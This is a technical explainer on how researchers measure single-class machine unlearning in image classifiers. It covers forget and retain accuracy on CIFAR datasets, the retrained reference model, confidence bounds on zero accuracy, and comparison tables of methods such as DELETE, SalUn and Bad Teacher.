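# Measuring whether an image classifier has forgotten one class: accuracy, membership inference and the harmonic mean

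## The task, the data splits and the retrained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that some of its training data no longer influences what it does. In single-class unlearning, the data to remove is everything under one label. For example, a classifier that distinguishes ten kinds of object should afterwards distinguish only nine, with no trace of the tenth. To judge the result, researchers measure accuracy on the forgotten class and on the others, and run a membership-inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. They compare the unlearned model with one trained without the class, and often combine two of the accuracies into a single score called H-Mean. These measurements all depend on which images are used and which model serves as the comparison.

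### What a classifier computes

An image classifier works in two stages. A stack of layers turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which capture whatever training found useful for separating the classes. In ResNet-18, the 18-layer network behind most of the results below, the list has 512 entries. One last linear layer then takes weighted sums of the features and produces a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

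p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, and accuracy is the share of images whose prediction matches their label. Accuracy therefore uses only the top class from the classifier's output, while a membership-inference attack can use the probabilities themselves.

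### Why anyone would remove a class

Face recognition is the usual motive for making a classifier forget a class. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that trains a face-recognition model on someone's photographs and opens it to the public. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the photographs from the model, and European data-protection law gives the person a right to have personal data erased. If each person is one class, complying with an erasure request means removing that person's class from the model.

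Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, tested forgetting one person with a classifier trained to recognise ten, using 400 training and 100 test photographs of each. The original model correctly identified the person to be forgotten in 97% of that person's test photographs. After they applied their method, DELETE, the model identified that person in none of them, and its accuracy on the other nine people fell from 99.22% to 97.67%.

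The example fits only a classifier with a fixed list of names. Many face systems instead compare the features of two photographs and report a match if they are similar enough. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) points out that deleting a person's images and retraining such a system does not make the person unlinkable, because the model also recognises people who were never in its training data. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) adapted several class-unlearning methods to these systems. The adapted methods lowered classification accuracy for the removed people but left each person's photographs clustered together and easy to retrieve. Besides privacy, the reasons for removing a class include backdoor defence, data poisoning and bias removal, according to *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026).

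### Four sets of images

The images fall into four sets, depending on whether they belong to the forgotten class or one of the remaining classes, and whether they were in the training set or held out for testing. A model has a separate accuracy on each set.

The standard datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. Each has 10,000 test images, and the images are spread evenly over the classes, so the split sizes within a dataset are the same whichever class is removed.

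| Set | Accuracy on it | Usual symbol | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, forgotten class | forget training accuracy | Acc_f | 5,000 | 500 |
| Training images, remaining classes | retain training accuracy | Acc_r | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Test images, forgotten class | forget test accuracy | Acc_ft | 1,000 | 100 |
| Test images, remaining classes | retain test accuracy | Acc_rt | 9,000 | 9,900 |

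The size of each split limits how finely its accuracy can be measured. On CIFAR-100, the forgotten class has 100 test images, so a forget test accuracy of 1% means that the model classified one of them correctly.

### The retrained model

The retrained model is a classifier trained from scratch, with the original recipe, on only the remaining training images. Nearly every paper treats it as the ideal because no image of the forgotten class has influenced its weights. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) states that the unlearned model should behave like the one that retraining would have produced. The standard concerns behaviour rather than weights because models with different weights can behave in the same way, as Xie, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Siamese Machine Unlearning with Knowledge Vaporization and Concentration*.

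A retrained model still assigns a class to a picture of the missing class. Chen and colleagues plotted where such pictures land and found them scattered among the other classes, mostly near the edges of the clusters. Zhou and colleagues give an example from image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. A model trained without dogs may label a dog as a cat or a cow. A good unlearned model should make similar mistakes.

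The retrained model also shows why removing a class differs from removing random images. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the two tasks by whether the forgotten images share one label or may come from any class. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Retrained without one class, the network classified 0% of the removed images correctly. Retrained without a random tenth of the training set, it classified 94.76% of them correctly, about the same as its 94.26% on the test set, because it had still trained on thousands of other images from each class. Zero accuracy on the removed images, which is the right result after removing a class, would therefore be a serious fault after removing random images.

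Between these two cases the ideal value can fall almost anywhere:

- Xie and colleagues removed 90% of the automobile images from CIFAR-10, and the retrained model still classified 79.82% of them correctly. The same experiment with dolphins on CIFAR-100 gave 27.88%.
- Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used a version of CIFAR-100 that groups the hundred classes under twenty broad labels. With the rocket pictures gone from a broad vehicle label, the retrained model still gave 10.74% of them the right label. With the sea pictures gone, the figure was 91.47%, presumably because other landscapes carry the same label and look much like the sea.

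The target accuracy on the forgotten data is zero only when an entire label is removed, and the "lower is better" arrows in single-class tables depend on this. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that the field has conflated undoing the effect of particular training examples with removing a wider behaviour that those examples only sample. For a whole class, the two goals nearly coincide because the forgotten set contains every training example of that class.

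Retraining is slow because removing one class leaves most of the training data, 90% in CIFAR-10 and 99% in CIFAR-100. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that retraining takes more computation as the dataset grows, and that removing a class hardly shrinks the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Fan and colleagues, retraining took about 42 minutes and their own method about two and a half. A laboratory can spend 42 minutes retraining once per experiment, so papers can report a retrained model beside their results. A company with a much larger model and a steady flow of erasure requests would have to repeat the full retraining for each request. It may also no longer hold the remaining data, because of storage costs or expiry rules, and then it cannot retrain at all.

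Approximate methods can take longer than retraining, though. Foster and colleagues timed Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to a model's weights, at 28,744 seconds for one CIFAR-100 class, compared with 1,805 seconds for retraining.

### How the methods work

The methods that appear in results tables fall into a few families.

- Random relabelling gives each forgotten image a wrong label picked at random and trains on the result. A related method, Learn to Unlearn, chooses the wrong labels with an adversarial attack, a change to the image computed to flip the model's prediction.
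- Gradient ascent (Negative Gradient in the table below) runs training in reverse on the forgotten images, so that each step raises the error on them.
- Boundary shifting moves the borders between classes. Boundary Shrink finds the nearest wrong class for each forgotten image and trains the model to give that answer.
- Distillation trains the model to copy the output probabilities of another model, the teacher. Bad Teacher pairs an incompetent teacher for the forgotten images with a competent one for the rest.
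- Saliency-based updates change only the weights that most affect the error on the forgotten images. SalUn by default picks the more influential half and combines this with random relabelling.
- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the remaining data alone and relies on the model losing the class through disuse.

Fisher Forgetting differs somewhat from these. It adds the most noise to the weights that matter more for the forgotten class than for the other classes.

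DELETE is a distillation method. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity before softmax. In the earlier example, where cat is the class to forget, the target for the photograph becomes 0% cat, 88.1% dog and 11.9% truck. Dog remains about seven times as likely as truck, as in the original model. Zhou and colleagues argue that relabelling harms the model because a single wrong label contains no information about the relative probabilities of the other classes.

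### One table of results

The comparison that Zhou and colleagues published alongside DELETE is a convenient running example because it reports all the common metrics for the same models. The setting is still current. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) also removes single classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 and a retrained reference.

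Zhou and colleagues trained the original ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the training data (epochs). They produced the retrained model the same way, but left out the forgotten class. They chose this class at random and used it for every method. They ran each method that works by further training for 20 epochs and searched for the best learning rate. Twenty epochs over 5,000 images is 100,000 image presentations, compared with 6.75 million for retraining.

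All values in the selection below are percentages. H-Mean is the harmonic mean of retain test accuracy and the drop in forget test accuracy. Attack success, which the paper labels MIA, is the share of forgotten training images that a membership-inference attack still classifies as training data.

| Model | Forget training (Acc_f) | Retain training (Acc_r) | Forget test (Acc_ft) | Retain test (Acc_rt) | H-Mean | Attack success (MIA) |
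|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 97.00 | 95.31 | – | 99.08 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95.20 | 96.09 | 0 |
| Random Label | 0.10 | 90.66 | 1.60 | 82.18 | 88.30 | 0 |
| Negative Gradient | 11.12 | 83.94 | 7.20 | 75.52 | 82.04 | 7.44 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.28 | 90.34 | 4.50 | 84.56 | 88.35 | 0.22 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 12.36 | 96.49 | 8.60 | 90.02 | 89.20 | 7.56 |
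| Bad Teacher (no remaining data) | 1.98 | 92.23 | 18.80 | 87.13 | 82.42 | 0.52 |
| Fisher Forget | 68.94 | 57.33 | 68.30 | 59.73 | 38.77 | 59.50 |
| DELETE | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95.03 | 96.00 | 0 |

After unlearning with Boundary Shrink, the model correctly labels 14 of the 5,000 training images of the forgotten class (0.28%) and 45 of its 1,000 test images (4.50%). The original model correctly labeled 970 of those test images. The unlearned model also misclassifies about 4,350 of the 45,000 remaining training images, all of which the original model got right, and accuracy on test images of the other nine classes falls from 95.31% to 84.56%. H-Mean, the harmonic mean of that 84.56 and the 92.5-point drop in test accuracy on the forgotten class, is 88.35. The membership inference attack classifies 11 of the 5,000 forgotten training images as training data (0.22%).

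Six of the seven unlearning methods shown used only the forgotten images; the exception, Fisher Forget, used some of the remaining data. Zhou and colleagues ruled out access to the remaining data because a real provider may not have it, so a weak row may reflect this restriction more than the method. As originally designed, Bad Teacher also trains on remaining data, but Zhou and colleagues removed that part to fit their rule. When they put it back, retain test accuracy rose from 87.13% to 94.98% and forget test accuracy fell from 18.80% to 0.30%. Saliency Unlearn, their name for SalUn, gained even more on the remaining classes, rising from 70.18% to 93.91%.

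The table also gives results for removing only one class, and some classes may be harder to remove than others. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) instead removes each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and reports the mean and the spread.

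## Accuracy on the forgotten class

The most direct check on a classifier that should have lost a class is to give it pictures of that class and count how often it still answers with the old label. For a set D of n images of the forgotten class f:

accuracy on D = (number of images in D for which f has the highest probability) / n

The original CIFAR-10 model in the running example has a forget training accuracy of 100% and a forget test accuracy of 97.00%. After perfect unlearning, both should be zero.

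### Names that clash

Papers write this quantity as Acc_f, A_f, FA (forget accuracy) or UA (unlearning accuracy), and UA has two opposite meanings. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), it is 1 minus the accuracy, so the retrained model has a UA of 100 and a fine-tuned model that still classifies about half the images correctly has 49.76. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), it is the accuracy, and lower is better. One network in that paper has a UA of 100 before any unlearning, whereas the same score in the 2023 paper means complete forgetting.

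A smaller inconsistency is whether the symbol refers to training or test images. Zhou and colleagues use Acc_f for training images, while *UnAct* (2026) and *Representation Unlearning* (2026) measure A_f on test images. Where a paper doesn't specify, readers can usually tell from the original model's accuracy. A ResNet-18 classifies almost all of its CIFAR training images correctly, so a value near 100 suggests training images, and one in the seventies on CIFAR-100 suggests test images. This method doesn't work for networks that fit their training data poorly, such as the Swin-T transformer that Zhou and colleagues also tested, whose accuracy before forgetting was 85.00% on training images and 82.70% on test images.

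### Why the target is zero for a whole class

The retrained model has never seen the label. If its last layer has no output for the missing class, it cannot give that answer. If the output is still there, training suppresses it. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and its slope with respect to the logit of class f is

∂L/∂z_f = p_f − 1 if the image belongs to f, and p_f otherwise

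With every image of f gone, only the second case occurs. The slope is always positive, so every training step pushes the logit down. In principle the logit could still be high on pictures unlike anything in the remaining data, but in practice it is not. *Source-Free Class Relearning* reports a forget test accuracy of 0.00% for retrained models on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The target of zero accuracy is also below chance, which some definitions overlook. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the goal as accuracy no better than random guessing, or no better than the model's normal performance on unseen data. The second standard suits their experiments, which remove 20% of the training samples, but neither suits forgetting a whole class. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%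 accuracy. Negative Gradient scores 11.12% on training images and 7.20% on test images, so it would roughly meet that standard. Zhou and colleagues rightly count this as incomplete forgetting, because a model trained without the class would never predict that label.

### When the target is above zero

The target rises above zero when other images with the same label stay in the training set. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, measured this for three kinds of removal. With ResNet-18, the retrained model classified the following percentages of the removed data correctly:

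| What is removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| A whole class | 0 | 0 |
| A subclass inside a larger label | 26.57 | 24.00 |
| Individual images | 92.06 | 69.58 |

The last row describes ordinary generalisation, as when Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. *Representation Unlearning* omits forget accuracy for random removal. In an extreme case, *Challenging Forgets* (2024) searched CIFAR-10 for the sets of images that are hardest to forget, and even models retrained without those images labelled nearly all of them correctly.

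For subclasses, the target depends on which other subclasses share the label, as with Foster and colleagues' rockets and seas. In the official CIFAR-100 groups, which *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists, rocket is grouped with lawn-mower, streetcar, tank and tractor, none of which looks much like a rocket, while sea is grouped with cloud, forest, mountain and plain. *NOVO* (2025) also uses the shared label to explain why its accuracy on forgotten images stayed higher for subclasses than for whole classes. Vahedifar and colleagues used touch-sensor recordings of twenty people who each performed five actions four times. After the researchers removed one of the four repetitions of an action, the retrained ResNet-18 still labelled 86.67% of the removed data correctly.

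Vahedifar and colleagues write that forget accuracy "should not be minimized blindly". In their CIFAR-100 subclass test, Bad Teacher left an accuracy of 17.00%, below the retrained model's 24.00%, so treating lower scores as better would rank it above retraining. A score well below the retrained model's suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answer on those images, which makes them stand out instead of erasing them. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls this over-forgetting and finds that relabelling methods run at a high learning rate can predict the substituted labels with high confidence, with accuracy on the forgotten images at zero.

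*Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that earlier methods aimed for the lowest possible forget accuracy, instead of matching the retrained model's accuracy, because nobody knows that accuracy without retraining. This does no harm when forgetting a whole class, since the target is known in advance. Forget accuracy is therefore one of the few unlearning measurements that a company could interpret without training a reference model.

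### Training and test images can disagree

In the running example, the model unlearned with Bad Teacher correctly labels 99 of the forgotten class's 5,000 training images (1.98%) but 188 of its 1,000 test images (18.80%). For Boundary Shrink, the figures are 0.28% and 4.50%. Judged on the training images alone, both methods would appear to have almost entirely succeeded.

The likely mechanism is a kind of overfitting. These methods train on the forgotten images with new targets, and a large network can learn the new answers for those 5,000 pictures without losing the general pattern it uses to recognize the class, so new pictures of the class still get the old label. Two other results from Zhou and colleagues fit this explanation. When they froze the last layer and let only the feature layers change, the gap persisted, at 4.14% on training images against 24.80% on test images for Bad Teacher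 and 1.12% against 9.30% for Boundary Shrink. When Bad Teacher also trained on the remaining data, the gap disappeared, with 0.34% on training images and 0.30% on test images. The paper does not test the mechanism directly.

Some methods err in the other direction, leaving higher accuracy on the forgotten class's training images than on its test images. Negative Gradient leaves 11.12% and 7.20%, and Learn to Unlearn leaves 12.36% and 8.60%. This is plausibly because the original model was more confident about the images it had trained on, so more of them are still classified correctly when the class is only partly forgotten. Zhou and colleagues produced the same pattern by deliberately weakening their own method, DELETE. When they set the target probability for the forgotten class to half its original value instead of zero, the model correctly labelled 91.84% of the training images and 76.80%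 of the test images.

*Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports both values as 1 minus accuracy, calling them UA for training images and UA_tf for test images. For one method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, UA was 9.1% and UA_tf was 20.0%, so the model still recognised about 91% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

The relative importance of the two measures depends on the purpose. In the face-recognition case, a person who asks for erasure presumably does not want the system to recognise them in a new photograph, and only accuracy on test images measures that. Forget training accuracy is closer to a check that the optimisation worked, because most methods adjust the model on those same images. Low forget training accuracy is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless forget test accuracy is low too.

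### How much a zero can prove

Test images have a drawback, which is that there are few of them. Suppose the unlearned model would still recognise a fraction p of all pictures of the forgotten class. The probability that it recognises none of n independent test images is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level is the one that makes the probability 0.05:

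(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025), in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, give the size of Tiny ImageNet as 50 test images per class. The bounds are then:

| Dataset | Test images of the forgotten class | Value of one image | Upper bound when none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
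| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1 point | 3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 2 points | 6% |

Zero accuracy on the forgotten class is about ten times as informative on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100. The face-recognition experiment with DELETE used 100 test photographs of the forgotten person, so its zero is compatible with a model that still recognises that person in up to 3% of new photographs.

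The same arithmetic shows which differences between methods are too small to interpret. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues report a forget test accuracy of 0 for Boundary Shrink, 1.00% for Random Label and 3.00% for Bad Teacher, which correspond to zero, one and three images out of 100. One correct image in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7%, so the order of the first two methods could easily reverse on another hundred images. Bad Teacher's gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-100, 1.60% against 3.00%, is also within the noise. Its gap on CIFAR-10 is well outside the noise, because 188 correct test images out of 1,000 give a 95% interval of about 16% to 21%, far above the training accuracy of 1.98%.

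These bounds assume new pictures of the same kind as the test set, not photographs from a different source. They also do not cover the variation between runs of the same method, which can be very large. Vahedifar and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on the remaining data, with three random seeds, and report a mean accuracy on the forgotten class of 26.23% with a standard deviation of 45.44 points. That is the largest standard deviation three accuracies with this mean can have, so two of the runs must have ended at about zero and the third near 79%. SalUn's mean of 22.07% and standard deviation of 38.22 points imply the same split, with the third run near 66%. A paper that reported only one run could have shown complete success or clear failure, depending on the seed.

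### One class is not enough

Accuracy varies between classes as well as between runs. The best evidence comes from the main results of Wang and colleagues, who removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, and ten CIFAR-100 classes from apple to bottle. The original ResNet-18's accuracy on the class to be forgotten was 94.42 ± 5.45% on CIFAR-10 and 77.03 ± 21.24% on CIFAR-100. For VGG19, an older network, the CIFAR-100 figure was 69.09 ± 30.27%. Sampling error explains little of this variation, since 100 images give a standard error of about 4 points at 77% accuracy. *Source-Free Class Relearning* reports accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class, and its original model ranged from 89.0% on cats to 97.9% on automobiles.

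That spread shows that classes start at very different accuracies before unlearning. A fall to zero from 40% is a smaller change than a fall from 98%, and a method that always lowered accuracy by the same amount would look thorough on one class and ineffective on another. In the table of Zhou and colleagues, the single forgotten CIFAR-100 class started at 67.00%, while the other 99 averaged 77.79%. The spread does not by itself prove that some classes are harder to remove. Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared reached zero on average, which leaves no room for differences between classes.

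*UnAct* sensibly fixes five classes per dataset before any experiment, which rules out picking the flattering ones afterwards, and plots the worst of the five beside the mean. The mean is better for comparing methods and is also more precise. Zero correct answers across five CIFAR-100 classes is zero out of 500, which lowers the upper bound on the average accuracy from 3% to 0.6%. The bound for each separate class stays at 3%, however. The worst case is more relevant to a person requesting erasure, because the request concerns one particular class.

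### What a zero leaves out

Accuracy counts only the top class, so if the model gives a cat picture a 49% probability of being a cat and 51% of being a dog, the picture counts as forgotten, just as it would if the probability of cat were zero. The weakened versions of DELETE show how coarse this measure is. When the target was half the original probability, forget test accuracy fell only from 97.00% to 76.80%. It was 37.30% with a target of a quarter and zero with a target of zero. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then faster once other classes began to overtake the forgotten one.

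Zero accuracy on the forgotten class doesn't show which classes the model predicts instead. A model that labels every automobile a truck and one that labels every automobile a frog both score zero, although only the first resembles a retrained model. Setting the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity at prediction time would also produce a perfect score of zero, without changing the weights or removing the features of the class.

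A badly damaged model can also have zero accuracy on the forgotten class. In another variant of DELETE, Zhou and colleagues flattened the target probabilities of the other classes, so the model no longer learned which of those classes a forgotten picture most resembled. In the most extreme setting, forget accuracy was zero on both training and test images, but the model correctly classified only 18.81% of the test images from the other nine classes.

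## Accuracy on the remaining classes

The flattened variant of DELETE shows why every results table also needs a measure of what the model has kept. Researchers compute the same accuracy as before on the other classes, once on training images and once on test images. Because the CIFAR classes are equal in size, either figure is a plain average over classes:

retain accuracy = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ_{c ≠ f} a_c

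K is the number of classes, f is the forgotten class, and a_c is the share of class c's images that the model labels correctly.

Retain training accuracy (Acc_r) measures how well the model still classifies the pictures it trained on from the remaining classes. Retain test accuracy (Acc_rt) measures how well it classifies new pictures from those classes, which is what users would notice. Neither measures forgetting, since the original model in the running example has forgotten nothing and scores 100% on the first and 95.31% on the second.

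### Why training accuracy saturates

A ResNet-18 learns almost every CIFAR training image, so retain training accuracy starts at or near 100%. Any method that continues training on the remaining data also trains on the same images used to compute this metric. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the fine-tuned model has a retain training accuracy of 99.53%, compared with 100% for the retrained model, a gap of 0.47 points. On test images, the accuracies are 93.83% and 95.20%, a gap of 1.37 points. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 0.67 points on training images and 3.49 points on test images.

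Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, report a more extreme case. They removed single CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over ten choices of class. ROSU is their method, and ℓ1-sparse fine-tunes the model with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

| Model | Forgotten class | Retain training | Retain test |
|---|---|---|---|
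| Retrained model | 0.00 | 99.98 | 77.80 |
| Fine-tuning | 84.44 | 99.98 | 78.34 |
| ROSU | 0.12 | 99.98 | 77.78 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 0.00 | 99.98 | 77.53 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.00 | 99.98 | 74.92 |

All five models have the same accuracy on training images, but their test accuracies differ by up to 3.4 points. The fine-tuned model has the highest retain test accuracy, but it still recognises most of the forgotten class. Fisher Forgetting does very well here, although Zhou and colleagues measured a retain test accuracy of only 54.68% for it on the same dataset, so a method's score can vary widely between studies.

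There is also a theoretical reason to expect the tie. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed random relabelling combined with ordinary training on all the remaining data. They used a simplified model, logistic regression with at least as many parameters as training examples. In the limit, the unlearned model agrees on average with the retrained model on every remaining training example. It can still differ on new examples, to the extent that their features overlap with those of the forgotten examples.

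Accuracy on the remaining classes' training images is more informative for methods that don't use those images to forget, but it still understates the harm. On CIFAR-100, Random Label scores 3.4 points below the retrained model on training images and 10.7 points below it on test images. The network's greater confidence on its training images plausibly explains the smaller drop there too.

### Two meanings of "test accuracy"

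Many papers report a column called test accuracy, or TA, which can mean accuracy on the remaining classes' test images or on the whole test set. For a forgotten class the difference can be large. The retrained CIFAR-10 model gets 95.20% of the nine remaining classes right and none of the tenth, so on all ten classes it scores

0.9 × 95.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.68%

The original model scores 95.48% on the same ten classes. A model that forgets one class perfectly therefore appears to lose almost ten points, and all but a tenth of a point of that drop comes from forgetting the class. On CIFAR-100 the forgotten class makes up only 1% of the test set, so including it lowers the retrained model's accuracy by less than a point, from 77.64% on 99 classes to 76.86% on all hundred.

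The whole-set version is also higher when a model fails to forget. One of the weakened variants of DELETE still recognises 76.80% of the forgotten class's test images and scores 95.31% on the other classes, so its accuracy over all ten classes is 93.46%. The full method forgets the class completely, and its accuracy over all ten is 85.53%.

Recent papers that state a convention for whole-class forgetting leave the forgotten class out of test accuracy. Cai and colleagues do so explicitly, and Zhou and colleagues define Acc_rt to exclude it. Liu and colleagues use "test accuracy" for accuracy without the forgotten class in class-wise experiments and for accuracy on the whole test set when they remove random images. Their exclusion is hard to defend because the class-wise experiments removed only half of a class's training images, so the model should still be able to classify the omitted class.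 Dolgova and Stich, who also removed parts of classes, kept the affected class in the test set and reported its accuracy separately as well.

If a paper does not state whether its test set includes the forgotten class, the retrained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually shows which it used. For a ResNet-18, accuracy near 95% means that the test set excludes the class, and accuracy near 86% means that it includes it. On CIFAR-100 the two values are too close to tell apart.

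Even with the forgotten class excluded, the average accuracy depends on which class was forgotten. Suppose a model scores 95% over ten classes but 89% on cats. Leaving out the cats raises the average to 95.67% without any change to the model. Cai and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model without each class in turn, and the retain test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. In the running example, DELETE scores 0.17 points below the retrained model, or about 15 of 9,000 images. If two papers report results for different forgotten classes, the choice of class alone could produce a difference of that size.

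### Why accuracy can rise after unlearning

Removing a class can make a classifier better at the others, because it takes away one possible wrong answer. Suppose the model keeps all its logits but can no longer choose class f. A dog picture that it labelled correctly stays correct, since dog still has the highest logit. A dog picture that it mistook for a cat, the class now gone, moves to the runner-up, which may well be dog. So

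new accuracy = old accuracy + share of remaining images with f first and the right class second

and the change can never be negative. Real unlearning also alters the weights, which can add damage on top of this gain.

With one class in a hundred removed, the gain is too small to see. Zhou and colleagues also removed larger groups from CIFAR-100, and there it becomes plain. Each column below gives retain test accuracy on the classes that remain:

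| Classes removed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.79 | 77.66 | 77.72 | 77.54 | 77.74 |
| Retrained model | 77.64 | 78.09 | 78.63 | 79.08 | 80.35 |
| DELETE | 76.57 | 76.78 | 77.76 | 77.61 | 79.30 |

The retrained model's advantage over the original grows steadily, to 2.6 points at twenty classes. Redirected mistakes may not explain the whole gain, because the retrained model also had a different training run with fewer classes to learn, but the trend matches the arithmetic.

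The original model is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring retention. After removing twenty classes, DELETE is 1.6 points more accurate on the remaining classes than the original model, so it seems to have done no harm. But it is about one point less accurate than the retrained model, which had the same chance to benefit from the removal.

### What an average can hide

A fall of 5 points in the average over nine classes could mean that every class lost 5 points, or that eight classes are unchanged and the ninth lost 45. With more classes, even a small fall in the average can hide a large loss in one class. DELETE's retain test accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 1.07 points below the retrained model's, a net difference of about 106 images out of 9,900. That could be roughly one image from each class or every test image of a single class.

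Uneven damage is also the more likely kind, since similar classes share features. If a network recognises cats partly by fur and pointed ears, an update that suppresses the response to those features will affect dogs more than trucks. Dolgova and Stich derived a formula for this in a simple case, linear regression with one deleted example, x_f. Gradient ascent on that example raises the expected squared error on a retained example x_q, relative to retraining, by approximately

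c × (x_q · x_f)²

where c does not depend on x_q. The dot product measures how far the two feature vectors point the same way. Examples at right angles to the deleted one are unaffected to this order, and doubling the overlap quadruples the harm.

The same pattern appears in deep networks. Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), by gradient ascent in one experiment and by random relabelling in another, with ten repeats. In both, the digits whose features were closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining. A feature plot by Zhou and colleagues suggests that Boundary Shrink also affects the remaining classes unevenly. Some keep their clusters, while the images assigned to another scatter across the feature space.

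### How large the local damage can be

The largest measured effects come from experiments that remove part of a label. This is harder than removing a whole class because the model must keep using the label for other pictures.

In their main experiments, Dolgova and Stich deleted half or 90% of the couch images from CIFAR-100, using ResNet-56 and five runs. The 90% test removes 450 training images and leaves 50, which the model should still classify correctly. The retrained model gets 98.8% of those 50 right. Influence Unlearning, which estimates the effect of the deleted images on the weights and subtracts it, gets only 17.6% of them right, about the same as its 19.2% on the deleted images. It still does well on the usual measures. Its accuracy on the whole test set is 69.1%, only 2.7 points below retraining, and its accuracy on the deleted images is close to the retrained model's 17.2%.

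A loss of 81 points on the 50 retained couch images lowers the overall retain training accuracy by only 0.08 points, because they make up 0.1% of the remaining training set. Dolgova and Stich preferred settings that kept more than 70% accuracy on these images whenever a method had any, so careless tuning does not explain the loss. Their own method, which replaces random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on similar retained images, reaches 75.6% on the 50 couch images. This is the highest accuracy among the methods that forget most of the deleted images, but it is still 23 points below retraining.

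When half the couch pictures are deleted, Influence Unlearning is also less accurate than retraining on new pictures, by 0.6 points on the whole test set and 17.6 points on couches. Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern for five other classes and for a small vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

The other two studies use the twenty broad labels of CIFAR-100, each covering five subclasses. The model predicts only the broad label and must forget one subclass. In *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026) reported test accuracy on the four sibling subclasses separately from accuracy on all 99 remaining ones. Their original ResNet-18 scored 82.83% on both. DELETE and Bad Teacher had similar accuracy on all the remaining subclasses, at 77.69% and 78.01%, but DELETE scored only 40.57% on the siblings, compared with 77.41%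 for Bad Teacher.

The siblings make up 400 of the 9,900 remaining test images, so DELETE's 42-point loss on them accounts for only 1.7 points of its 5.1-point drop in overall accuracy. Bad Teacher's overall accuracy fell by a similar amount, but the loss was spread almost evenly over the subclasses.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, ran a similar test with one subclass, aquarium fish, and three random seeds. They split the remaining subclasses into an adjacent set, the other four kinds of fish, and a remote set of 95 unrelated subclasses. The last column below combines the two sets in proportion to their size, giving the figure that would appear in a conventional table.

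| ResNet-18, test accuracy | Aquarium fish | Four other fish | 95 remote subclasses | All 99 remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.00 | 80.00 | 85.33 | 85.11 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.00 | 59.00 | 80.57 | 79.70 |
| SalUn | 3.00 | 34.90 | 71.78 | 70.29 |
| DELETE | 0.67 | 2.83 | 82.09 | 78.89 |
| Method of Cheng and colleagues | 2.33 | 78.17 | 81.10 | 80.98 |

After DELETE, the classifier recognises almost no fish. After SalUn, it still recognises a third of the other fish, yet DELETE's conventional average is more than eight points higher. On the same average, DELETE is only two points behind the method of Cheng and colleagues, after which the classifier recognises most of the other fish. That method includes a second training stage specifically to restore accuracy on the adjacent set.

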